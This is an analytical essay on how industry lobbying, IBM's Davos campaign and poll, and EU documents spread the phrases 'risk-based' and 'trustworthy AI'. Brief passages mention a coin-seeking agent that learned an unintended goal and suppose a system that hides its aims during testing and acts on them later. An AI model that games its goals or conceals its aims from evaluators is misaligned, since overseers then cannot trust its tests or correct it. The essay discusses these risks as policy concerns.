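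The commission wanted licences for some of the systems in between and called for EU-wide rules along the same lines. Meyer (2019), in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold*, reported the next day that German ideas about data tended to spread to other countries, and that Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, was German and had promised a proposal on AI.

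The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had complained about the tone of the ethics guidelines, attacked the plan at once. In a statement that Meyer quotes, its analyst Eline Chivot wrote that a European law on this model would be "a blueprint on what to do to fail in the digital economy". AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that had long wanted tighter rules, welcomed parts of the plan but doubted that anybody could sort thousands of systems neatly by their potential harm. These reactions fit poorly with the theory that industry planted the tiers. But the Center objected to how strict the plan was, and a company could dislike licences and still be glad that most systems would escape regulation.

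IBM's public campaign for rules scaled to risk began in January 2020, three months after the German report. The Commission's White Paper on AI, published in February, mentioned the German scheme by name and proposed a simpler one, in which an application would generally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were likely to bring significant risks. IBM's campaign may have encouraged the Commission, but it came too late to be the origin of the idea.

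The Commission's proposal of April 2021 moved closer to the German pyramid by adding outright bans. It described three classes of risk: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. Most people now count four in the finished Act, because they treat systems with only transparency duties, such as chatbots that must reveal they are machines, as a tier of "limited" risk. The German image also reappeared in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Kop's commentary on the proposal, which listed "Pyramid of Criticality" among its keywords. Because "criticality pyramid" is a much rarer expression than "risk-based", its reappearance is stronger evidence of German influence, although the wording was Kop's and not the Commission's.

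One EU document is unusually direct evidence of a deliberate effort to spread the phrase "risk-based" beyond the EU. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, began negotiating a treaty on AI in 2022. Ebers cites the document, which set out the terms for joining these talks and under which the EU was to push the Council of Europe towards a risk-based approach "fully compatible with the AI Act". The negotiators finished the treaty in the summer of 2024, at nearly the same time as the Act, and Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) observe in *Regulating AI from Europe* that both were labelled "risk-based".

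Canada is a less certain case. Stix attributes the risk-based design of its 2022 bill to European influence, but a Canadian directive of 2010, mentioned in the paper by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, already required departments to assess new programmes in proportion to the privacy risk. The bill's drafters could have taken its categories from Brussels and its general approach from their own civil service. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects such selective borrowing to be normal for AI, because no regulator yet knows which rules work. Crum bases this forecast on the nature of the technology and the text of the Act rather than on a count of actual borrowing.

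### Why the Commission wanted tiers

Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"*, suggests why officials might have chosen the risk-based approach themselves. From Commission documents and interviews with experts, Paul concludes that the Commission used risk analysis to build a common European market for AI that could compete with the rest of the world. Paul finds the two usual explanations incomplete: that ranking risks is a rational way to solve problems, and that it makes a regulator look legitimate.

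On this account, the tiers serve a commercial purpose. Nobody knew what "AI" covered or which parts of it were dangerous, and companies hesitate to invest in a market that uncertain. By sorting uses into forbidden, controlled and free, the Commission gave firms categories they could plan around. Banning a few uses on moral grounds and controlling others tightly, "at least discursively" as Paul adds, also gave Europe a trademark. It could sell its AI as trusted because it had visibly acted against untrustworthy AI.

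Paul's argument connects the two phrases, since "risk-based" rules give people a reason to believe that AI is "trustworthy". It also makes industry's influence harder to isolate, because a Commission that wanted a thriving market would have favored much of what trade associations asked for even if they had not asked. Under this argument, the Commission could still have been sincere about safety, since a dangerous product would have ruined the trademark.

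Ebers accepts that risk-based regulation is right for AI but argues that important parts of the Act are not risk-based. A law that balances risks against costs should weigh a system's benefits, and the Act mostly ignores them. The lists of banned and high-risk uses came from political bargaining and had little evidence behind them, and the Commission admitted that good data on harms from AI were scarce. The lists also cover the wrong systems. A tool that finds duplicate files can fall into a high-risk category because of the sector it serves, unless its maker can show and document that it is not high-risk, while the Act does not cover autonomous weapons.

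The sharpest disagreement with the Act concerns its rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added during the negotiations. Ebers argues that these rules are inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach, partly because nobody can calculate the probability of a "systemic" harm as an insurer calculates the probability of a fire. Ebers considers the threshold of 10^25 operations a poor substitute for such a calculation because smaller models can be just as risky.

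Ebers acknowledges that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association for technology companies, supported this research. The views are Ebers's own, and some of the criticisms would please the industry's opponents, such as the point that violations of fundamental rights do not come in degrees, so a sliding scale of risk protects those rights badly. Still, Ebers makes the same argument about the label "risk-based" that BusinessEurope makes about data protection. In both cases, an official adopts the label, and a critic then measures the law against a stricter meaning of it and concludes that there is too much regulation.

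Under the stricter meaning, the rules on the most capable models look like a mistake, because the probability of losing control over AI can't be measured. The EU's lawmakers kept the phrase but used the looser meaning, in which duties grow with the possible harm. Opponents of those rules could use the phrase to argue against them, but the lawmakers still included them.

### What a trade association does with the words now

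Bitkom's *Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026) is a guide for businesses from Germany's main digital trade association, which has more than 2,300 members. Employees of IBM, Airbus and the consultancies BCG and KPMG helped write it, as did university researchers. Bitkom produced it with AI Grid, a network for young scientists that the German research ministry funds, so even in this guide it is hard to separate the industry's language from the government's.

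By 2026 the trade association Bitkom was taking its vocabulary from the law. It defines trustworthy AI by what the AI Act requires, and its glossary lists human oversight, robustness and safety, transparency, fairness and accountability. These are five of the expert group's seven requirements, but Bitkom attributes them to the Act. Its definition omits the earlier test that AI be lawful, ethical and robust.

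Bitkom says openly that "responsible AI" is not a legal term. It derives the meaning from the EU AI Act's duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight. Those duties apply to high-risk systems, so the maker of a spam filter could call its product responsible without having to meet any of them.

Bitkom describes the guide's perspective as risk-based and reports that the discussion has recently moved from "trustworthy" and "responsible" AI to "AI governance", meaning the continuous management of systems after a company has installed them. Its reason is that trust is not a permanent property of a product. Bitkom recommends "a reasonable level of mistrust" and warns that a system can comply with every rule and still behave badly. This is quite different from using "trustworthy" as a sales label, although consultancies that help write such a guide also sell advice on governance.

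Its main chapters cover security, fairness and explainability. The glossary has entries for hallucinations and for attacks that hide instructions in a model's input, but none for alignment or loss of control. A manual for companies that install other people's models has little reason to discuss human extinction, so the omission is weak evidence that other topics were crowded out. The security chapter does warn that AI agents can act before a person has time to intervene, and that one faulty step can set off failures across several connected systems.

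## Sponsored events, commissioned polls and public relations work

Governments wrote most of the documents that spread the phrases, but companies campaigned around those documents with their own events, polls and papers. IBM's January 2020 campaign is unusually easy to follow because IBM published most of it under its own name. Four weeks later the European Commission published its White Paper on AI, so readers can compare what IBM asked for with what the Commission proposed.

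### IBM at Davos

On 21 January 2020, IBM released *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper that called for a "risk-based AI governance policy framework". IBM used "precision regulation" to mean rules aimed at particular uses of AI. It wanted companies to appoint a lead AI ethics official, assess each system's potential for harm, tell people when they use AI, explain important decisions and test for bias, with greater duties for riskier systems.

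The next day IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, hosted a panel in Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting. According to IBM's press release, the speakers included OECD secretary-general Ángel Gurría, White House deputy chief of staff Chris Liddell and the head of Siemens. A CNN presenter moderated. IBM also launched its Policy Lab at the event. VentureBeat, a technology news site, called the Lab a think tank, but both of its directors worked in IBM's government affairs department, so it was in effect a company policy team with a more neutral name.

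IBM was fairly open about its motive. Its vice president for government affairs, Christopher Padilla, told Bloomberg that if companies just said no or waited, governments would react to some scandal with "more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation". Brody and Carville (2020) wrote in *The next frontier in tech policy* that IBM wanted rules that might be stricter than industry alone would produce but less strict than governments might impose. They also saw a commercial motive, since IBM had lagged behind its competitors for years and taking a leading part in the debate on regulation would bring it attention again.

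Murray (2017) reported that IBM's CEO, Ginni Rometty, released the company's "principles for transparency and trust" at Davos in January 2017, well over a year before the EU expert group existed. At the same meeting, she said that AI would not lead to a robot takeover, according to *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover* (Zillman, 2017).

A company that wanted talk of trust to replace talk of catastrophe might behave this way, but so might a chief executive who sincerely found the takeover story silly and wanted to discuss something else. Rometty did address control, telling a panel that "humans need to remain in control of it", according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017). By 2020 IBM no longer raised the subject in its material. The worries it listed beside its paper were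 opaque systems making life-critical decisions, harmful content online and job losses.

### What the poll asked

The campaign's headline figure came from a poll in which, according to IBM, 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred "a precision regulation approach for technology", while less than 10% in either region supported "broad regulation of tech". A politician who read this would probably conclude that voters wanted light, targeted rules.

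IBM had commissioned the poll from Morning Consult, a polling company, which surveyed 3,259 adults online in the United States and six European countries between 8 and 13 January. The slides of Morning Consult's *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020) include the exact question. Respondents read two descriptions and chose the one closer to their own view:

| Label | Description | US | Europe |
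|---|---|---|---|
| Precision regulation | "carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology" | 62% | 70% |
| Broad regulation | "bans the use of the entire technology" | 7% | 9% |
| Don't know / not sure | | 31% | 21% |

The respondents rejected a total ban. In ordinary English, "broad regulation" means a law that covers a lot, and hardly anyone would take it to mean prohibition. IBM made a trivial finding useful by reporting the result with the two labels but without their descriptions.

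The choice also left out most of the positions people hold about AI. Someone who wanted licences for all powerful systems, or strict duties for every developer, had to pick "precision" or "don't know". So did anyone who agreed with *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, by the digital rights group Access Now. The large share of "don't know" answers, nearly a third in the United States, may partly reflect these missing options. The question also asked only about "technology", not AI in particular.

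The label's own effect on respondents is harder to judge. "Precision" sounds competent, and the words "carefully" and "harmful" make the option more attractive. But the alternative was so extreme that precision would probably have won under any name. To measure the label's effect, a pollster would have to show half the respondents the descriptions without labels, and Morning Consult reported no such test.

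Other answers in the same poll suggest that people wanted quite a lot of regulation. When Morning Consult asked about "regulating artificial intelligence", with no mention of precision, 60% of Americans and 70% of Europeans were in favour. About seven in ten respondents overall supported testing AI systems for bias and security both before and after sale.

Morning Consult also asked about five specific proposals, which match the five duties in IBM's paper, including the appointment of an official "responsible for trustworthy artificial intelligence". That proposal was the least popular, at 63%. The interviews ended only eight days before IBM published the paper, so IBM had almost certainly chosen its proposals before it saw the results. Testing a finished programme on voters is not improper, but the poll measured opinion of IBM's programme, not what people would have asked for themselves.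 None of the questions concerned loss of human control or other catastrophic risks, so the results cannot show whether people cared about them.

The figure may not have had much effect. Neither Bloomberg's reporters nor VentureBeat mentioned the poll in their articles on the campaign. IBM evidently found polling worthwhile, though, because it worked with Morning Consult again during the pandemic. In a summary of that survey, IBM wrote that "more than two thirds (62%)" of respondents strongly supported action to protect consumer data, although 62% is less than two thirds.

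### The same people in several organisations

Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, the Policy Lab's directors, wrote the paper on precision regulation. Hagemann, in Washington, had come from two think tanks and specialised in "soft law", standards and guidance that courts cannot enforce. Leclerc, in Brussels, led IBM's work on EU affairs.

According to the biography in the paper, Leclerc was a policy director from 2013 to 2015 at DigitalEurope, the trade association that Ursula Pachl later accused of removing the "red lines" from the ethics guidelines. DigitalEurope sent its paper on risk-based data protection to a Dutch official in 2013, the year Leclerc became a policy director there, but that does not show that Leclerc worked on it. The biography also says that when IBM's paper appeared, Leclerc chaired a policy committee at BSA, a trade association for software companies, and was vice-chair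 of the digital committee at the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU.

An official who consulted IBM, BSA and the Chamber about AI could therefore have received three replies that one person had helped to shape, and mistaken them for three independent opinions. Such careers are normal in Brussels, and other companies also sat on those committees. But the overlap is a good reason not to treat trade associations as independent sources when several of them use the same phrase.

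Associations could also take up officials' wording. In the White Paper, the European Commission wrote that each duty should fall on whoever is "best placed to address any potential risks". BSA agreed in its response, *AI for Europe*, asking for responsibility to go to "the actor best placed to identify and mitigate potential harms".

Brody and Carville report that IBM had also worked directly with the Trump administration on its approach to AI regulation since the summer of 2019, and had advised the EU expert group. In early January 2020, the White House issued guidelines for federal agencies that stressed avoiding burdensome controls. If IBM influenced them, it did so through that earlier work, because the Davos panel took place later.

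### IBM's paper beside the White Paper

The Commission published its White Paper on 19 February. On most points it has something in common with IBM's paper, but nearly all the common ground is older than both:

| Point | IBM, January 2020 | Commission, February 2020 | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by risk | Companies assess their own systems | The law lists risky sectors, and normally both sector and use must be risky | The German Data Ethics Commission's five levels |
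| Who has duties | "Providers" and "owners", according to their role | Whoever is best placed, such as the developer or the deployer | A similar split in the GDPR |
| Disclosure | Tell people about AI, depending on the risk | Tell people when they deal with AI, unless it is obvious | GDPR rules on automated decisions |
| Records | Audit trails for training data | Records of training data, and sometimes the data themselves | The expert group's call for traceability |
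| Testing | Companies test for bias, guided by agreed standards | Compulsory assessment before sale, perhaps including the algorithm | EU product safety checks |
| Liability | Some protection for companies that certify to standards | Perhaps an easier burden of proof for victims | EU product liability law |
| Human oversight | One factor in judging the risk | A duty for high-risk systems | The first of the expert group's seven requirements |

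The two papers are most alike in the first four rows, where IBM was repeating ideas that were already common. They differ where IBM had the most to lose. IBM thought companies could do their testing "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", but the Commission proposed such requirements. IBM wanted certified companies to have some protection from lawsuits, while the Commission was asking whether to make lawsuits easier. The Commission did not require an ethics official, and it wrote of a "risk-based approach" rather than using IBM's rarer phrase, "precision regulation", which would have been the best evidence of copying.

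The dates also make it less likely that IBM was the source. An early version of the White Paper leaked on 17 January, four days before IBM published. *The Regulation of AI*, by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, dates this draft to mid-December 2019. Gasparotti and Harta (2020) analysed the draft in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence* for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank. One of the Commission's three options was already "mandatory risk-based requirements" for high-risk AI, with a test that combined sensitive sectors and risky uses, and they thought that the Commission preferred this option.

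IBM could still have influenced the details. Gasparotti and Harta complained that the leaked draft mentioned transparency and accountability but otherwise left the content of the requirements open. By February the Commission had a full list covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. IBM had published overlapping proposals in the meantime. But the Commission named the expert group's guidelines as its starting point, and they fit the list better than IBM's paper does, particularly on human oversight. The Commission also had feedback from more than 350 organisations that had tried out the guidelines in the second half of 2019. IBM's membership of the expert group probably mattered more than its week in Davos.

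The drafts also differed on facial recognition. The leaked version raised the possibility of banning it in public places for three to five years, but a later draft did not, as Science|Business' *European Commission white paper will consider mandatory testing for 'high-risk' AI* reported in February. IBM had just published a poll in which the only alternative to precision regulation was a ban, and its own recommendations on facial recognition also called for precision regulation. At most, IBM encouraged officials to drop an idea they were already inclined to drop, since Gasparotti and Harta noted that the leaked draft itself discouraged the ban.

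Neither IBM nor the Commission treated loss of control as a problem to regulate. For the Commission, the main risks concerned fundamental rights, safety and liability, and its example of a safety risk was a self-driving car that misidentifies an object. It also assumed away much of the alignment problem by writing that developers largely constrain how AI behaves and that "humans determine and programme the goals" a system should optimise for. The coin-seeking agent in Bengio and colleagues' report is a counterexample, because it learned a different goal from the one its designers chose.

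Nothing in IBM's paper would have prompted that sentence. By April 2019, the expert group had already cut most of its passage on long-term risks. IBM's silence on those risks was typical of the time and probably had little effect.

In its comments on the draft AI Act the following year, IBM (2021) repeated that the law should regulate high-risk uses, "not the AI technology itself", and spelled out what this meant for its own products. It said many of them were general-purpose tools that customers trained with their own data, and asked the Commission to exclude such tools from the definition of an AI system. It also proposed that suppliers of "pre-trained models" should not count as providers under the law.

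IBM's main example was a workspace for data scientists, which poses little catastrophic risk. But the same exemption would have covered the maker of a far more capable model, whatever the model could do. IBM did not need to mention or even consider catastrophic risk to ask for a rule that would have left the likeliest source of that risk outside the law.

### A policy centre that companies pay for

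Unlike IBM, which spoke in its own name, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) speaks for a wider group. In 2021 it was paid for by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth and 80 member companies. General Counsel News' *Centre for Information Policy Leadership President Bojana Bellamy Named* quotes a Politico profile that named Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Huawei and Tencent among the members. On its membership page, CIPL offers members a part in its white papers, as well as round tables, retreats and delegation visits with regulators, so their fees pay for both research and access to officials.

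A month before the Commission proposed the AI Act, CIPL (2021) published its recommendations on a "risk-based approach" to AI. It wanted the law to cover only high-risk applications. Companies would themselves assess a system's likely harms to decide whether it was high-risk, and any examples of high-risk systems in the law would be presumptions they could rebut. They would then weigh the system's benefits and the drawbacks of not using it, and match their safeguards to the risk. According to LexBlog's (2021) summary of the paper, CIPL also wanted regulators to tolerate honest mistakes and treat enforcement as a last resort.

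CIPL cited a project called Open Loop as evidence that self-assessment works. Ten start-ups had assessed the impact of their own AI products, and CIPL reported that all ten became better at identifying risks. CIPL did not mention in the text that this was a Facebook project, although its footnote links to Facebook's website. Ten volunteers with no comparison group are thin evidence. Facebook also helped to fund CIPL and would have to follow the rule that CIPL was citing the project to support.

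CIPL also listed uses of AI that it said carried little or no risk and should stay outside the law. Many are harmless, such as spam filtering and warehouse management. Others describe a general ability, such as "to improve language understanding". Large language models grew out of work on that ability, and the most capable of them are now the main reason for the Act's rules on systemic risk. Treating language understanding as low-risk was an easy mistake to make in 2021, and it follows from sorting AI by its immediate purpose.

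In its response to the consultation, CIPL (2021) was "pleased to see" that the Commission's proposal incorporated several of its recommendations. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Responds to the EU Commission's Consultation on the Draft AI Act* (2021) listed some of them: regulating only high-risk AI, defining it by use instead of by rigid sectors, letting companies assess their own products, and setting up a board.

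CIPL depends on members' fees and has good reason to report successes, so this list should be discounted somewhat. In its February 2020 White Paper, the Commission had already limited its main requirements to high-risk AI and suggested a committee of experts. CIPL is more likely to have influenced the move away from sectors, because the White Paper normally counted AI as high-risk only if it was used in a risky sector, and the proposal dropped that condition. CIPL's paper came out in the last month of drafting, too late to have caused that change, but CIPL had also answered the White Paper consultation in June 2020. Many other organisations did the same, so its contribution is hard to separate from theirs. CIPL did not get its way on the German scheme, which it had dismissed as too complex for most organisations, because the Commission then moved closer to that scheme by adding bans.

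CIPL, which described itself as a think tank, and IBM sent the Commission comments on the draft Act at about the same time. Both supported measures to "foster trust in AI without hindering its responsible development". The identical wording is unlikely to be a coincidence. One may have copied the other, or both may have used a third text. CIPL generally writes its responses with input from its members, but that does not show who wrote the phrase first or whether IBM contributed to CIPL's response.

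The two also wanted much the same thing on general-purpose AI. CIPL recommended that the organisation deploying a system should be mainly responsible for obeying the law, since the developer could not know how customers would use it. This division is reasonable for a biased hiring tool, but it works badly for a dangerous ability that is already in the model when the customer receives it, because the developer is the one who can test for it and remove it.

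### What events and publicity can do

Persuading Brussels was probably not the main purpose of the Davos panel, since nobody from the Commission was on it. Gurría did not need persuading either. The OECD, which he headed, had adopted its AI principles eight months earlier, and IBM had praised them in the paper setting out its wishes, published the day before the panel. The event probably did more for IBM's standing than for its arguments, since the company appeared beside the head of the organisation whose principles it had quoted, with a television journalist asking the questions.

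Voluntary pledges can serve a similar purpose. In its comments on the AI Act, IBM cited its signing of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge backed by the Vatican, and its work for the EU expert group as signs that it could develop technology responsibly "without hindering innovation". It asked for precision regulation in the next sentence.

Events of this kind continued after IBM's campaign. At Davos in January 2026, the chief executive of the magazine company TIME hosted a round table for people from technology companies, universities and government. Digital Watch's *Davos roundtable calls for responsible AI growth* reports that they discussed how to make rapid progress without sacrificing safety and accountability, and that harm to children was a major theme. Safety was thus part of a discussion about responsible AI, although the word "safety" can cover both protecting children who use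 chatbots and preventing the loss of human control over AI.

IBM (2020) distributed its announcement through PR Newswire, a service that sends companies' press releases to news sites, and the trade site TMCnet ran it under the heading "TMCnet News". Readers there read about "precision regulation" in IBM's own words, with the poll figures but without the definition of "broad". Neither the release nor the policy paper credits a public relations firm, but IBM may still have had help from one, because these firms normally write text that clients publish under their own names.

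Rometty later became a senior adviser at Teneo, a firm that advises company leaders (Teneo, *A Conversation with Ginni Rometty*, transcript, 2021). Rometty had already retired from IBM by then, so the role is not evidence that Teneo was involved in the campaign. Showing that a public relations firm chose or promoted a phrase would require its contract, its brief from the client or an early draft, and companies have little reason to publish these.

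## Discourse analyses: what researchers find in the texts

Companies seldom publish their contracts with public relations firms, but anyone can read ethics guidelines, draft laws and corporate principles. Researchers who suspect that industry shaped the language of AI policy have therefore searched these texts for signs of that influence, mostly using discourse analysis.

The analyst chooses a set of texts, reads them several times, marks the relevant passages and sorts them into themes. For each passage, the analyst asks how the writers name things, whom they hold responsible, how they argue and what they leave out. Critical discourse analysts add a theory of power. They assume that wording favours some groups over others and try to show which.

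A guideline might say that "organisations should manage the ethical challenges that AI raises". An analyst might point out that this wording makes AI seem to arrive by itself, without anyone deciding to build it, and that it gives the job of managing the challenges to organisations instead of courts. Both observations are fair, but the writer may not have intended either implication, and readers may not have noticed them. A second analyst might have picked a different sentence, which makes the method hard to check. Some researchers instead count words, which other researchers can repeat exactly, but a count ignores what the word means in context.

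### A word that rival camps can share

Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, analysed the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines and the policy recommendations that followed in June. They asked whether "trustworthy AI" is what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an "empty signifier", a word whose meaning stays open enough for groups with conflicting aims to unite behind it. Their example is "sustainability". Supporters of green growth take it to mean investing in energy-saving technology, while degrowth activists take it to mean using much less energy, and both can campaign for it together. The vagueness is useful because a precise definition would split the coalition.

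Laclau argues that the members of such a coalition are unequal. One group gets its reading of the word accepted as common sense, which he calls hegemony, but it has to keep the word's meaning vague enough that its allies stay in the coalition.

Stamboliev and Christiaens match each part of the EU definition of trustworthy AI to a camp, with legal experts standing for "lawful", academic ethicists and civil society for "ethical", and industry with its engineers for "robust". Each camp could support trustworthy AI with its own part in mind. Stamboliev and Christiaens conclude that the term did unite the camps, but with industry in the lead.

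Part of the evidence is the order of events in the guidelines, in which companies innovate and ethicists then deal with the damage. The expert group wanted "to best support AI development, deployment and use" and hoped that trustworthiness would give producers a competitive advantage.

The group's section on tensions covers only clashes between ethical principles, but Stamboliev and Christiaens think the more serious clash is often between a principle and profit. When Amazon's CV-screening software turned out to be biased against women, fairness conflicted with cheap screening, not with another ethical value.

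Their last piece of evidence is the checklist at the end of the guidelines, which has questions only a manager could answer, such as whether "you" assessed the data in "your data sets". The list of people to involve names departments inside the company, such as human resources and quality assurance.

The checklist is the weakest of these points, because voluntary guidelines for companies would address managers even if critics of industry had written them. The group wrote that nobody should go ahead with a system in a form that allows no ethically acceptable trade-off, so Stamboliev and Christiaens go too far when they say that the guidelines leave no room to ask whether to pursue an AI project at all. The passages they quote from the companion report are mostly about competition and retraining workers, but the report also recommended that governments explore binding rules. The documents do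 talk about competitiveness, but this does not show that the language came from industry, because the Commission also wanted a competitive market.

The theory also assumes that every coalition has a dominant member, so Stamboliev and Christiaens were bound to find one and only had to decide which. They admit that ethics and industry overlap in practice and call their work "a partial reading". Their camps fit poorly with Smuha's account of the negotiations, in which the longest argument, over long-term risks, often did not divide the members by the kind of organisation they came from.

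Stamboliev and Christiaens treat robustness as industry's demand, which leaves no place in their scheme for people who want more of it because they fear losing control of AI. The expert group asked for robustness because AI can cause unintentional harm even when its makers mean well, a concern close to the worry about alignment. Stamboliev and Christiaens recommend that ethicists stop cooperating on industry's terms and fight for their own meaning of "trustworthy", "even at the expense of robustness". Giving up robustness could be a mistake from the standpoint of catastrophic risk.

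"Empty" also fits later uses of the phrase better than it fits the document the researchers chose, which defined the phrase in detail. The G20 ministers endorsed the phrase without defining it, so they are a much better example of rivals uniting behind a term open to interpretation.

Talib (2023) is a second analysis of the same two EU documents. It examines the values assumed in them, with particular attention to neoliberal economics.

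### Trust as rhetoric, and whether machines can earn it

*The trustification of AI* (Bareis, 2024) examines the AI Act as well as the guidelines, and complains that the "entire EU regulatory framework lacks a single definition of trust". Under the Act, the maker or an outside body carries out a conformity assessment of high-risk systems, and the EU presents the result as a mark of trustworthiness. Bareis finds this slightly circular, as though AI regulation were trustworthy because the EU had produced it.

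The charge of circularity is a little unfair, because makers of high-risk systems must meet concrete requirements such as keeping logs and arranging human oversight. But Bareis is right that lawmakers can set these requirements without saying what trust is or whether anyone should feel it.

Bareis thinks the talk of trust makes AI seem acceptable and attracts investment, and also hides conflicts in which somebody has to lose. Making a system less discriminatory can reduce its accuracy, for example, and stronger privacy can hurt a business that depends on data. A politician who promises "trustworthy AI" does not have to say who will lose. Bareis warns that this could backfire, because people who discover that the reassuring term hid a trade-off may trust the regulator less.

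Bareis makes a conceptual argument with selected examples rather than analysing a fixed set of documents. Bareis quotes Stamboliev and Christiaens for the claim that the phrase unites rivals, and relies largely on reports by campaign groups for claims about lobbyists' influence. Bareis's argument therefore gives Stamboliev and Christiaens's conclusion little independent support.

Bareis also explains the philosophical objection behind Metzinger's attack on the phrase. Trustworthiness usually involves one party who trusts, another who is trusted, and a matter the trust concerns. You might trust a neighbour to feed your cat but not to do your taxes. Engineers tend to translate this into reliability, the probability that an item will perform its function under given conditions for a given time.

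For philosophers such as Annette Baier and Karen Jones, this translation loses what is special about trust, our reliance on other people's goodwill. Jones wrote that "my old car is reliable rather than trustworthy". Others say the trusted party must be under a moral obligation. On these views, a machine has neither goodwill nor obligations.

Bareis replies that people respond to some machines as "quasi-others", things that seem like persons. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that mostly turned people's statements back into questions, and people still confided in it. People can feel trust and betrayal even if the machine feels nothing. This explains why people trust machines, but it does not make the machines trustworthy. If anything, it is a reason for caution, since people can trust a fluent chatbot without good reason.

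Like the expert group, Bareis treats trust in a system as including trust in the people around it, but adds that ordinary users cannot check all those people and need institutions to do it for them.

If "trustworthy" means reliable, a regulator can test for it, but only for a known function under known conditions. A general-purpose model has no single function, and nobody can list all the conditions it will be used under. For example, an agent that had learned to go to a coin's usual place was reliable only until researchers moved the coin.

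The objection also assumes that a machine has no aims of its own. People who worry about alignment think training could give a system aims its makers never chose. Philosophers could argue about whether such a system has a will in Jones's sense, but if it hid those aims during testing and acted on them later, this would look more like a betrayal than a breakdown. "Trustworthy" might then be the right word, and it would set a very demanding standard.

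### The same words before and after a draft law

Evers (2024), in *Talking Past Each Other?*, compared the European Commission with Google and Microsoft. The study covered 2017 to June 2023 and used 24 documents, including ethical principles, blog posts, the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the companies' responses to consultations.

Evers distinguished lexical congruence, where organisations use the same words, from semantic congruence, where they also mean the same thing and share the assumptions behind it. Two parties who both want "transparency" have lexical congruence, but they lack semantic congruence if one wants a public explanation of how a product works and the other wants its source code.

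In the texts on voluntary rules, Evers found a great deal of the first and a fair amount of the second. The three lists of principles all included safety, privacy, accountability and fairness under almost the same names. On fairness, all three writers concentrated on bias in AI systems and expected technical fixes to reduce it. The agreement broke down in the texts on binding law, as the example of transparency shows:

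| | Commission | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principles | Explain systems, document data and algorithms, tell people when they are dealing with AI | No separate principle, but promises explanations and ways to appeal | Be open about how and why AI is used and about its limits, and make its behaviour understandable |
| 2021 proposal for the AI Act | Authorities may demand full access to training and testing data, and also to source code | Objects | Objects |

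Both companies cited security, data protection, trade secrets and technical difficulties. Google argued that handing over datasets could expose personal information, and that keeping data for inspectors might mean storing what EU privacy law would otherwise require it to delete. Nobody had needed to raise this objection while transparency was only a principle. Evers acknowledges that it could be a pretext or a real problem.

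The argument over fairness was not simply between ethics and profit. The Commission wanted the training data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Google answered that perfect data was not technically feasible. Microsoft added that good data alone would not make a system fair, because its design and use matter too. The expert group's guidelines had taken a similarly broad view of bias, which the Commission narrowed in the draft law. Evers thinks Microsoft mainly wanted looser rules that set a result and let companies choose how to reach it, but its criticism was still sound.

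Evers does not claim that the proposal caused the change, and the choice of documents gives another reason to doubt the obvious reading, that companies agree with ethical language as long as it requires nothing of them. At least seven of the 13 company texts filed under voluntary rules date from 2022 or 2023, after the proposal, so the contrast is partly between kinds of document. Companies use a page of principles to make broad commitments and a consultation response to object to particular articles. But the dates also show that the companies kept using the shared language in public while they were disputing the law's details with the Commission, which fits the suspicion that the public language reveals little about what they want.

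Another problem is that Evers counts the 2019 guidelines as the Commission's own words. The expert group, which included a Google representative, wrote them. Some similarity is to be expected between Google's principles and a text it helped negotiate.

Evers found that the Commission and both companies used the term "risk-based" rules and meant the same thing by it. In this sample the Commission adopted the approach first, in its 2020 White Paper, and the companies endorsed it in their responses, so Evers suggests that the Commission may have influenced them. This is a counterexample to the idea that industry always supplies the words. But the sample contains only 24 documents, and the approach may have appeared earlier elsewhere. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members have included both companies, was promoting risk-based data protection in 2013. A study limited to what companies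 publish under their own names will miss what their associations said earlier.

The agreement also had limits. The Commission wanted one law with detailed procedures for all sectors, while the companies preferred separate rules for each sector and targets they could meet in their own way.

Evers chose transparency and fairness for close reading partly because privacy and safety overlap with other laws, such as those on cybersecurity. This sensibly kept the study small, but it left out safety, the principle closest to catastrophic risk.

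### Words with two meanings

An empty signifier works because nobody settles what it means. Speakers can also benefit from a word that has two fairly clear meanings. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call this strategic polysemy in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy, the ordinary fact that one word can have several related senses, becomes strategic when a speaker gains from one sense with one audience and can fall back on another when somebody objects.

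Researchers coined the term "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting", for a practice they consider common in AI. A researcher or company gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition. The public hears the familiar meaning and is impressed or reassured, and if a critic complains, the speaker can point to the definition. The term applies even if the speaker doesn't intend the misunderstanding, as long as it is predictable and benefits the speaker's institution.

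One of their examples is "alignment". In public debate, the word suggests that an AI system shares human values, but developers often measure something much narrower, such as whether the model's answers score well with a program trained on people's preferences. When a company says it has aligned its model, customers may hear a moral assurance even though the company has only reported a technical result.

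LaCroix and colleagues say little about "trustworthiness", but they include it in a table where they translate inflated terms into plain ones. The entry refers readers to "honesty", which they translate as "Reliability under specific benchmarks". This is close to Jones's point about the car. A buyer who reads "trustworthy" on a product page may imagine something like good character, while the seller can defend the word by citing a test score.

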